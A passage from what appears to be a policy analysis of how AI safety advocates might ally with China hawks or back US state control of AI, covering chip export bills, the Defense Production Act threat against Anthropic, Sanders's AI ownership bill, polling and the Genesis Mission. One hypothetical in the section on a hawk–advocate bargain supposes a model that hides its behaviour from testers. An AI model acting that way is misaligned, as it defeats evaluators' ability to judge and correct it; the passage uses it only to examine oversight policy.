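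| Chip Security Act | Rep. Bill Huizenga (R), Rep. Bill Foster (D) | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Sen. Pete Ricketts (R) | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, with US controls if they refuse | Cleared for the final defence bill |

According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also backed the three later bills. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval the bills needed to go into the final defence bill. They were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

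Safety advocates were probably not the main cause of this turnaround. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, an allegation Beijing rejects. Licensing records also showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal strengthened the push for controls. By the end of the month both Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who was about to succeed him, supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Safety groups had helped keep the idea alive until then, but that contribution is hard to measure.

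Hawks also disagree among themselves about chips. A former congressman warns in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the three bills would repeat a mistake from 1998, when he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites with no American parts. He wants to beat China by getting other countries to build on American technology. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* made a similar case against the 2025 bill and called it protectionist.

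The two sides also disagreed about who should decide on chip exports. When Mast's bill proposed giving Congress a chance to block them, the activist Laura Loomer objected that it took control away from President Trump, and Sacks endorsed a post making the same complaint, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's talking points. His side wants to limit the president's discretion over AI, whereas a federal AGI project would greatly extend it. A legislator's vote for chip controls is therefore weak evidence of how they would vote on state control.

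Protecting model weights ought to be easier to agree on. In June 2025 the Republicans Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar and the Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Josh Gottheimer introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for defending advanced AI against theft. Weight security seems to have caused far less conflict than chips, perhaps because no large company loses sales when labs improve their security.

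### What hawks think of a federal AGI project

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*). The government would sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon would also give the work a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders.

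Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. That is a reason to want AGI early, but the commission's nearly 800-page report offered no real evidence that China was racing to build it and no plan for keeping it under control. Of the hawks' proposals, the commission's gives safety advocates the least. It also stops short of nationalization, since the companies would remain in private hands as well-paid contractors.

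Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave safety more weight. In *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, he forecast that some form of government AGI project would begin by 2027 or 2028. He thought private labs could not protect their model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also thought it reckless to leave private executives in command of superintelligence, since a government at least has a chain of command, courts and a legislature. He hoped that a secure American lead would give the project time to slow down during the most dangerous period. He thought the companies might stay privately owned and work with the Pentagon much as aircraft makers do.

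An advocate could accept most of that reasoning, but the last step is weak because the plan doesn't require anyone to use the lead for safety. Officials who had built the project to win could decide that the lead was never large enough.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report from Gladstone AI, a consultancy founded by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, examined what such a project would need in order to work. Drawing on interviews with security specialists and people inside AI labs, it found that data centres were vulnerable to cheap physical attacks, dependent on Chinese components and run by companies with weak defences against spies. It also treated containing the AI and overseeing the people in charge of it as conditions for a project. Gladstone is hawkish about China, but its findings support delaying a project at least as well as they support starting one. Most of the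 security work it recommends would be worthwhile with or without a government takeover.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues against a Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage an open bid for dominance before it succeeds, and they think the attempt would make the world less stable. They recommend deterrence instead. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to strengthen American chip manufacturing and military use of AI.

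The paper matters for alliances at home whether or not its forecast about rivals is right. A leading safety advocate wrote it with two men who have long records of work for the Pentagon, and their agreed programme includes chip controls and security for model weights but no federal AGI project. It is the clearest sign that advocates can offer hawks something substantial without backing state control. Advocates who do back state control would have the commission on their side, and probably Aschenbrenner, but they would be arguing against a prominent member of their own movement.

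The commission's agenda is also wider than AGI. The first recommendation in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is to combine the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. Advocates who want chip controls enforced could support that without taking a position on who should build AGI.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

The clearest case of hawks seeking state control was Hegseth's threat on 24 February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to override Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials spoke of using the software even if Anthropic did not agree.

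The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes its three parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII contains various other powers. The Biden administration used a Title VII power to make AI companies report on their training runs and test results, and Republicans called even that overreach.

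Hegseth's threat probably concerned Title I, and Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that its powers differ greatly in strength. The government often uses the power to have its orders filled first, which would have given it the same product as Anthropic's other customers, only sooner. The president may also compel a company to accept a contract, and may allocate its materials, services and facilities on the conditions he thinks national defence requires. Governments have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let a president use it.

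The government's legal case would have depended on what Hegseth demanded. If he wanted Claude without the contractual limits, the government could argue this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because it looks like an order for a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. It would also raise unsettled free speech questions. But a company that refuses a valid order risks criminal penalties, so the threat of an order can work even when its legality is doubtful.

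The department blacklisted Anthropic instead, which led to the conflicting court rulings of August and September. Still, the threat should worry any advocate who favours legal compulsion, because Hegseth wanted to use state control to remove restrictions that a developer had chosen for itself. The Act is also a poor tool for imposing restrictions, since Congress wrote it to make companies produce more. A president might try to allocate computing power away from a dangerous training run, but he would have to argue that stopping the work promoted national defence.

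Not all hawks in Congress want a stronger Act. Warren, who co-sponsored two of the main chip bills, and fellow Democratic Senator Andy Kim warned that using it this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act past its September 2026 expiry but might limit Title I's priority powers to declared emergencies. Libertarians object to the whole law. Grabow (2026) calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy in the Cato Institute's *The Defense Production Act*.

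### Karp's warning

A week after Hegseth's ultimatum, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told a summit in Washington that AI companies were inviting nationalization by threatening to take away white-collar jobs while refusing to serve the military. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, quotes him predicting a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree only that the government should take over the industry. By June he was telling CNBC that Sanders's plan for 50 percent public ownership would look moderate within two years, according to The Next Web.

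Karp warned companies about nationalization so that they would avoid it. Palantir also had money at stake. Its defence software depends on models from other companies, including Claude, so the blacklisting could have forced it to rebuild products mid-contract. His remarks are weak evidence about what voters want, but they show that one important hawk thinks AI companies should keep their independence if they serve the military. Helberg promoted the commission's project while advising Karp, which is consistent with Karp's warning because a large federal programme that hires contractors suits a contractor much better than public ownership does.

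### A bargain between hawks and safety advocates

Hawks could give safety advocates votes and access to the committees and agencies that handle defence and intelligence. In return, most would want the work to move quickly, the military to be able to use the results, and the details to stay secret. Safety advocates want tests that outsiders can trust and someone with the power to halt the work. Some provisions satisfy both groups. The judgements in the table are rough because hardly anyone has had to vote on most of these provisions.

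| Provision | Hawks | Safety advocates | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export limits and tracking | Mostly for | Mostly for | Already working |
| Protection of weights and vetting of staff | For | For, if outside evaluators keep access | Good |
| Government tests for cyber and biological weapons risks | For, if quick | For, if a bad result can delay release | Good until a model fails |
| Reports of serious incidents | For, if classified | For, with some publication | Possible |
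| Power to halt training or deployment | Only with a high threshold or a presidential waiver | Essential | Poor |
| Compulsory military access to models | Divided | Mostly against | Very poor |
| A federal race to AGI | Divided | Mostly against | Very poor |

Safety advocates and hawks could agree at first and later split over testing. Suppose that two months before the military plans to deploy its newest model, a federal project finds that the model hides its behavior from testers. Safety advocates would want to stop until researchers understood why. Many hawks would first ask how far ahead the United States was. If the law let the president waive the test on national security grounds, he would probably do so in exactly the cases advocates care about. But many hawks would never have voted for the project without that waiver.

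Secrecy poses a similar problem. Officials have good reasons to classify a test that shows how to build a pathogen, but they could also classify an embarrassing result. A compromise might let cleared outside experts see everything and report to Congress in private. That would be worth having, though advocates could no longer use the findings in public campaigns.

A private company can still refuse the government. Around the time of Hegseth's threat, someone asked OpenAI's head of national security partnerships whether its contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department an AGI. She said no, because "We control which models we deploy", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. A federal project would transfer that control to officials, so advocates would need a law that includes the power to stop the project before they gave up the company's power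 to refuse.

Some evidence weighs against this gloomy view of the halting power. The FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend dangerous models, had a Republican co-author. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to draw on contacts in industry and the intelligence community when AI systems malfunction. Hawks may also become more willing to stop a system after a serious accident, especially one that damaged the military's own networks. But the Act and the caucus both concern oversight of private developers, and halting a private system would set the government back less than halting its own flagship programme.

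### What winning the hawks could cost

Advocates already have many hawks' help on chips, so the gain from endorsing state control is only the help it would add. In the earlier table of invented figures, hawks' active help is worth 40 points and that of civil-liberties groups is worth 20. If endorsing a military-run project cut the chance of help from civil-liberties groups from 0.50 to 0.20, the campaign would lose 20 × 0.30, or 6 points. To make up for that, the chance of hawks' help would have to rise by 15 percentage points. That seems a lot to expect from people who disagree about whether the project should exist.

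Civil-liberties groups would object most to compulsory military access, and open-source researchers would object most to the project's secrecy. Some hawks would make that secrecy harder to defend because they also want more American open-weight models. Safety advocates could end up supporting a secret project and then arguing with their new allies over what the country should publish.

Chip controls carry a smaller political risk. They annoy chipmakers and free-market conservatives, and in 2025 they put advocates in conflict with the White House. But many of these critics already opposed safety regulation, and chip-control bills have kept Democrats such as Warren and Foster in the same coalition as Republicans such as Banks and Mast.

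The arguments advocates use to win over hawks could later be used against them. If a safety group had promoted a federal project as the way to beat China, opponents of a pause could quote its speeches. The group could reduce this risk by defending chip controls as a way to limit how many developers can build dangerous systems. That argument may persuade fewer hawks, but it would still support caution if the United States were several years ahead.

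## How would Republicans and Democrats respond?

In June 2026 Senator Sanders and President Trump both suggested that the public should own part of the leading AI companies, and senators from both parties objected, so the idea did not yet belong to one party. It could become a Democratic cause, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and their progressive wing sponsors the most ambitious AI bills. If it does, safety advocates who have endorsed state control could lose Republican support. No major safety group has lost support this way yet, so we can only estimate the risk from how politicians and voters have reacted to other people's proposals.

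### Sanders's ownership bill

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent of a company's equity, paid in the company's own shares. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with annual receipts of at least $200 million from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Those companies would owe it 90 days after the bill became law, and smaller ones once their receipts passed the threshold.

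The bill would reach far beyond the frontier developers. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the taxed businesses are worth about $14 trillion. Half of OpenAI, at the $852 billion March valuation Ziady cites, would supply only 6 percent of the fund. Most of the rest would presumably come from much larger chip and cloud companies.

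A company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI operations, and the government would take shares only in those. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes another rule, under which a company that issued new shares, even to pay its employees, would also have to give the government half that number of shares or otherwise cede half of the increase. Without a rule like this, companies could shrink the public's stake by issuing stock to others.

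Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress provided, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety, and others to people representing labour, privacy and public safety. This gives safety advocates a direct interest in the bill, though only one vote in seven. With half the shareholder votes, the commission could block a resolution but not pass one alone. Shareholders normally vote on directors and mergers, not on whether to release a product, so to stop a dangerous model the commission would probably have to work through directors it had helped elect.

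The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. If it held $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. Few technology companies pay shareholders close to 5 percent of their value in a year, so the fund might have to sell shares to cover the payments, and every sale would reduce the commission's votes. The bill's aims of paying dividends and controlling the companies could therefore conflict.

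Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, holds no more than 10 percent of any public company.

### Trump's interest in equity stakes

Trump had already made the government a shareholder in other industries. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the government held stakes in roughly 20 private companies by June 2026. One was a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, taken in August 2025. On 5 June Trump said the government might also take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, telling reporters, "It would be a beautiful thing."

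Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with the shares. According to TAG24, Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to start "Trump accounts" for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. They disagreed about who should get the money, whereas Sanders also wants the public to get votes.

The idea appears to have produced no agreement by early December. OpenAI discussed giving up some of its stock, but a deal might have needed an act of Congress. On 29 September several technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes as voluntary. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the approach "tremendous self-policing".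 Two days later, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump had told TIME, about stakes in the two companies, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

A safety group that endorsed a public stake in June as a bipartisan idea would have been relying on a president who never committed to it.

### What senators said

Semafor asked senators about government stakes that June. *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026) quotes Johnson and Fetterman, and the other reactions in the table come from *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026).

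| Senator | Party | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Schatz, Hawaii | Democrat | For | None quoted |
| Tim Kaine, Virginia | Democrat | Open but sceptical | Other bidders for defence contracts would expect to lose to a company the government part-owns |
| John Fetterman, Pennsylvania | Democrat | Against | Sanders's plan sounded "communist" |
| Angus King, Maine | Independent, sits with Democrats | Against | The government might hesitate to regulate a company whose profits it shares |
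| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Republican | Against ownership, warmer to a wealth fund | Would rather break up the big technology companies |
| Mike Rounds, South Dakota | Republican | Against | The government could be tied to one company when a better one appears |
| Ron Johnson, Wisconsin | Republican | Against | Wants government out of the private sector |

Senators within each party clearly disagree with one another, though seven is a small sample and Semafor published their reactions before Sanders released the bill's text. Fetterman and Johnson object on principle, so no redesign would satisfy them. Rounds objects to picking a company, which a levy on the whole industry would avoid. King's objection applies to any shareholding large enough to matter, and it is the one safety advocates should take most seriously.

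Hawley's answer is the most useful to advocates who hope to work with populist Republicans. He distrusts technology companies as much as Sanders does, and he joined the Republican rebellion against the moratorium on state AI laws. Yet he called big government and Big Tech nearly the two worst actors in America and did not want to put them together. Advocates could probably discuss a public fund with him, but a federal AGI project that absorbed the companies would combine big government with Big Tech.

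Democrats could also tax AI profits without public ownership. TAG24 reports that Elizabeth Warren has called for a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs. If that became the party's main proposal, advocates of public ownership would have fewer Democratic allies than Sanders's prominence suggests.

### The Humans First letter

Some of Trump's allies want much more government power over AI, but not ownership. In May 2026 more than 60 of them signed a letter asking him to make testing mandatory and to require government approval before companies deploy potentially dangerous models. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter, and Bannon signed it along with the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. The signers compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation.

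This is close to licensing, and it would become state control if officials could refuse a model for any reason. The signatories justified it on grounds of American strength and protecting the public from "unelected elites", meaning the heads of AI companies. They also praised Trump's leadership, so they may have pictured him approving the models.

The White House preferred light regulation. Axios reports that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asked, but did not require, companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review.

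A safety group that supports mandatory approval can therefore point to prominent conservatives who agree. We don't know whether those conservatives would tolerate public ownership. Bannon and Sanders have united in opposing data centres, but that is much easier than agreeing on who should own a company.

### Polls on public ownership

On 18 and 19 June, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about a bill that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Verasight told a random half of them that Sanders had proposed it and told the rest only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% among those who saw Sanders's name and 69% among those who didn't.

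Verasight's survey included a small test of a party cue on this question, and Sanders's name made little difference to overall support. The margin of error for the gap between the half who saw his name and the half who didn't is a little over 5 points, so the gap could be chance. But his name might have raised support among Democrats and reduced it by more among Republicans, with the two effects partly cancelling out in the average. Verasight's published tables can't settle this because they break the results down by age, not party. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) cites the survey as proof that the plan is popular "across the political spectrum", a claim those tables don't support.

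The support may also be shallow. Respondents had to choose a side on the stock transfer. When asked who should have the final say in a safety dispute, they could say they weren't sure, and 35% did, while 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies. The stock question also described a publicly owned fund without mentioning that presidential nominees would vote its shares.

There appears to be no published poll of both parties' views on public ownership of AI companies. The People's Policy Project's author, who favours public ownership, commissioned a poll of Democratic voters from the Center for Strategic Politics, published in September. He reports that far more of them would support public ownership and operation of AI than would oppose it, but he gives no comparable result for Republicans.

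Polls about government stakes in companies generally suggest that wording and sponsorship matter a lot. In August 2025, the month of the Intel deal, The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll in which 83% of Republicans favoured such stakes and 51% of Democrats opposed them. This reverses the parties' usual views on government and fits the idea that people follow their party. Yet in the same week, Napolitan News Service (2025) reported that just 23% of respondents said it was appropriate for government to take significant ownership. Both polls could be accurate if Republicans approve of Trump's deals but not of government ownership in general. By July 2026, a CNBC poll found voters wary of government ownership, according to Opinion Today (2026).

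Advocates shouldn't count on Republican approval of Trump's stakes carrying over to a commission that Sanders designed.

### Have views on AI divided by party since 2025?

Republican and Democratic voters now differ more about AI companies than about AI rules. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the annual Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia and Meta. Much of the change came from Democrats, who have grown more sceptical of AI and the industry.

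Support for AI rules remains high in both parties. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from 10 and 11 June. AIPI campaigns for stronger AI rules, though its questions on testing and formal review included critics' arguments.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Support government safety testing | 56% | 65% |
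| Support a formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Prefer required review to voluntary review | 70% | 62% |
| Prefer government-led standards to company-led ones | 67% | 61% |

The question on testing began with a statement that the federal government was already working with AI companies on it. This may have reminded Democrats that the testers would work for Trump, which would explain why they supported testing less than Republicans did. When the question was about rules in general, Democrats were more supportive.

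Other surveys show a similar pattern. In a Fox News (2026) poll from May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first. Republicans also accept quite strong government powers. In *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 81% of about 750 Republican voters said the government should be able to delay an AI system's release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat. ARI lobbies for AI safety, and its question assumed that the experts were right about the threat, but 81% is still high for Republicans.

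Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government could regulate AI effectively. So the voters who most distrust AI companies are also more likely to distrust the government that would take control of them.

### The midterms and the bills to ban superintelligence

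The midterms of 3 November gave Democrats 56 Senate seats, up from 47, and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). The cost of living and corruption dominated the campaign, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). But Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll result does not show which AI policy they wanted.

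Progressives quickly claimed a mandate. On 4 November Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the party should begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Axios reported that Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was already Sanders's House partner on such a ban.

The details of their bills come from Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), a hostile commentary. It says Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. By November, the House bill had 12 co-sponsors, all Democrats, and neither bill had received a hearing. Both would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any AI system whose training used at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the EU's AI Act also uses. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence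 had its staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit their intellectual property and assets.

The ban is a form of regulation, but it comes close to state control. The new department would decide when work on large models could resume, and the government could take the technology of a company that broke the law. Opponents could call that penalty nationalization, even though the purpose is to stop the work rather than run it.

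The bills' sponsorship creates a partisan problem for advocates even if they never endorse public ownership. In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, most voters wanted to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. But if only Democrats sponsor the bills, Republican voters may start to see the ban as a Democratic policy. Sanders's name on both the ban and the stock levy also makes it easier for opponents to treat them as one programme. A safety group that wants the ban would do better to find a Republican co-sponsor than to support the levy.

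Even moderate legislation could lose bipartisan support. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan may advance her revised FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

### The votes in the new Congress

The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats have 259 House seats, so later results could slightly reduce the number of House Republicans they need. Its last column shows what would happen on an ownership bill if King and Fetterman kept their June positions.

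| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes | If King and Fetterman vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 13 |

Advocates can realistically aim to win four Republican senators for a testing bill or chip controls. Winning four for public ownership looks much harder, since Hawley, the most sympathetic Republican Semafor quoted, rejected government ownership itself.

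Democrats could try to avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass taxes and spending by a simple majority. Sanders's levy is a tax, so part of it might qualify. But the Senate's rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, and the requirement to break up companies would probably fail that test. The commission's power to vote the shares might fail too. The remaining bill could create a large public fund, the part of the plan that matters least for safety, with little control over the companies.

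Trump could still veto an ownership bill. Before the election he said, "I'll become Mr. Veto", and added that at some point "we'll probably make deals", according to NPR. Overriding him would take votes from 31 House Republicans and at least 11 Republican senators, and nothing Republicans in Congress have said suggests that so many would defy him over it.

Public ownership could pass before 2029 only if Trump wanted it. Given what his officials discussed in June, he would be most likely to accept a passive fund that paid families. By endorsing public ownership, advocates could lose standing with free-market conservatives and still get a law that gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous model.

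### Whose control would it be?

Until his term ends on 20 January 2029, Trump would appoint the head of any federal AGI project, sign any order under the Defense Production Act and nominate the commissioners in Sanders's bill. A list from Congress would limit his choice of commissioners, but he could refuse to nominate anyone. The bill summary has no rule for voting the shares while the seats are empty.

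Democrats have recent reasons to worry about how Trump would use such powers. His administration blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. After Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that it changed its position within a week, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. The government had no votes on Nvidia's board, whereas Sanders's bill would give half the votes in such companies to people Trump had nominated.

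Democratic leaders were preparing to restrain the president. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer promised to wrap him in "legislative razor wire". State control of AI would give the president more to run, so a Democrat who likes public ownership in principle could consistently oppose it until 2029, or insist on a commission that he couldn't dismiss.

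Republicans have the opposite incentive. They may tolerate public stakes while Trump controls them, as their voters did in August 2025. But the next president would inherit the shares, staff and legal powers, and now that Republicans have lost Congress in the midterms, that president must look fairly likely to be a Democrat. This makes Sacks's warning about a "central government AI" more persuasive to Republicans.

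Safety advocates face a timing problem that neither party shares. Many of them think the most dangerous systems could arrive before 2029, so control that began only under the next president might come too late. But if they ask for it sooner, they are asking Democrats to trust Trump with it. A law passed now that took effect in 2029 might be easier for both parties to accept. Neither could be sure who would use it, so both would have a reason to write strict limits into it. But for the next two years, safety would depend on the companies and whatever ordinary regulation Congress could pass.

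## What do the Genesis Mission and other federal programmes show?

By December 2026 the federal government had three national AI initiatives under way, and none of them put officials in control of a frontier developer. The Genesis Mission pays for scientific research that uses AI, the White House accord is a set of safety promises by six companies, and the Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials who coordinate policy. None of the three seems to have provoked senators the way public ownership did in June, but this doesn't show that Washington would accept more government involvement in AI, because all three leave the companies' owners in charge.

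### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Department of Energy to build and run the American Science and Security Platform. This shared system is meant to combine the supercomputers at the department's national laboratories with cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the work, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies.

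The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion energy and biotechnology. It had 90 days to find computing resources, 120 to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 to review its robotic laboratories. It had until 21 August 2026, 270 days in total, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

Companies take part by agreement, so the programme's rules don't bind a frontier developer that wants nothing from the platform. Companies that join can sign research partnerships and share models or data, and the department must set policies on trade secrets and on who owns the resulting inventions. The security rules for people who want to use the platform are strict. The department must vet them, and they must follow the law on classified information, privacy and exports.

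### Money and results by late 2026

The order came with no money, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority. They thought the early work matched a $150 million appropriation Congress had already made for AI models at the department.

A year later, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Industry partners had promised another $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing time and access to models. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work in three offices at about $468 million. The two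 figures cover different offices, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of the cut. In early December, the department was still spending at the previous year's level under a stopgap due to expire on the 11th.

The department had unveiled the platform by then, but it had mostly awards to show. It chose 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026). The 12 larger awards announced on 8 October average about $13 million. One company will simulate a fusion device to plan its operation, and a university team will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). It is too early to know whether the Mission will meet its official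 goal of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the comparison is misleading about state control of AI. The Manhattan Project's main goal was to build, in secret, a weapon that the government would own. The Genesis Mission spreads modest grants over nearly 300 projects, most of them at universities. It does not aim to build AGI, and it does not require frontier developers to surrender shares, hand over models or ask permission for training runs.

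The language still matters politically, because people who want a federal race to AGI use the same comparison. Trump added to the confusion on 29 September, when he ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The Department of Energy therefore announced the October awards under the title *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), although the projects concern subjects such as rare-earth chemistry and particle accelerators. A safety group that supported this funding while campaigning to ban superintelligence would have to explain the apparent contradiction.

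One reason for caution about the Mission's aims is that the $150 million appropriation covers "self-improving" AI models, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note, with uses such as designing more efficient chips. The platform must also support large-scale model training. A future president could try to turn it into the start of an AGI project, but that would take far more money than Congress has been willing to provide, and probably the help of the companies that already know how to train frontier models.

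### Who welcomed the Mission and who objected

Scientists and companies wanted to take part. The department said its funding call drew the largest response in its history, and the Mission's consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July to around 70 by November. This interest is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the policy, since people will apply for a grant from a programme they would have designed differently.

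Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler made the scientific case for the Mission in the journal *Science*. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that they wanted open-source models, and data and code that the public could examine. That should please open-source researchers, although the order did not settle who could use the platform.

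The complaint most likely to worry scientists is that Gil's office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil has denied reports of this, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, but they are plausible because the order brought no new funding and agencies presumably found much of their $5 billion in existing budgets. In *Launching The Genesis Mission Without NASA*, NASA Watch made the smaller complaint that the launch documents never mentioned the space agency.

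Sokhansanj and Arnold did not oppose the Mission, but they wanted safeguards for it. Their main example is biology, where tools that speed up drug development might also make it easier to enhance a dangerous pathogen. The White House ordered new rules for risky biological research in May 2025, but several were unfinished when Genesis began. They also noted that federal rules clearly cover government-funded research but may not cover a private scientist who takes a federal model and runs the experiments independently. They thought the Mission could help the government learn enough to govern such work, which is a reason for safety advocates to support it.

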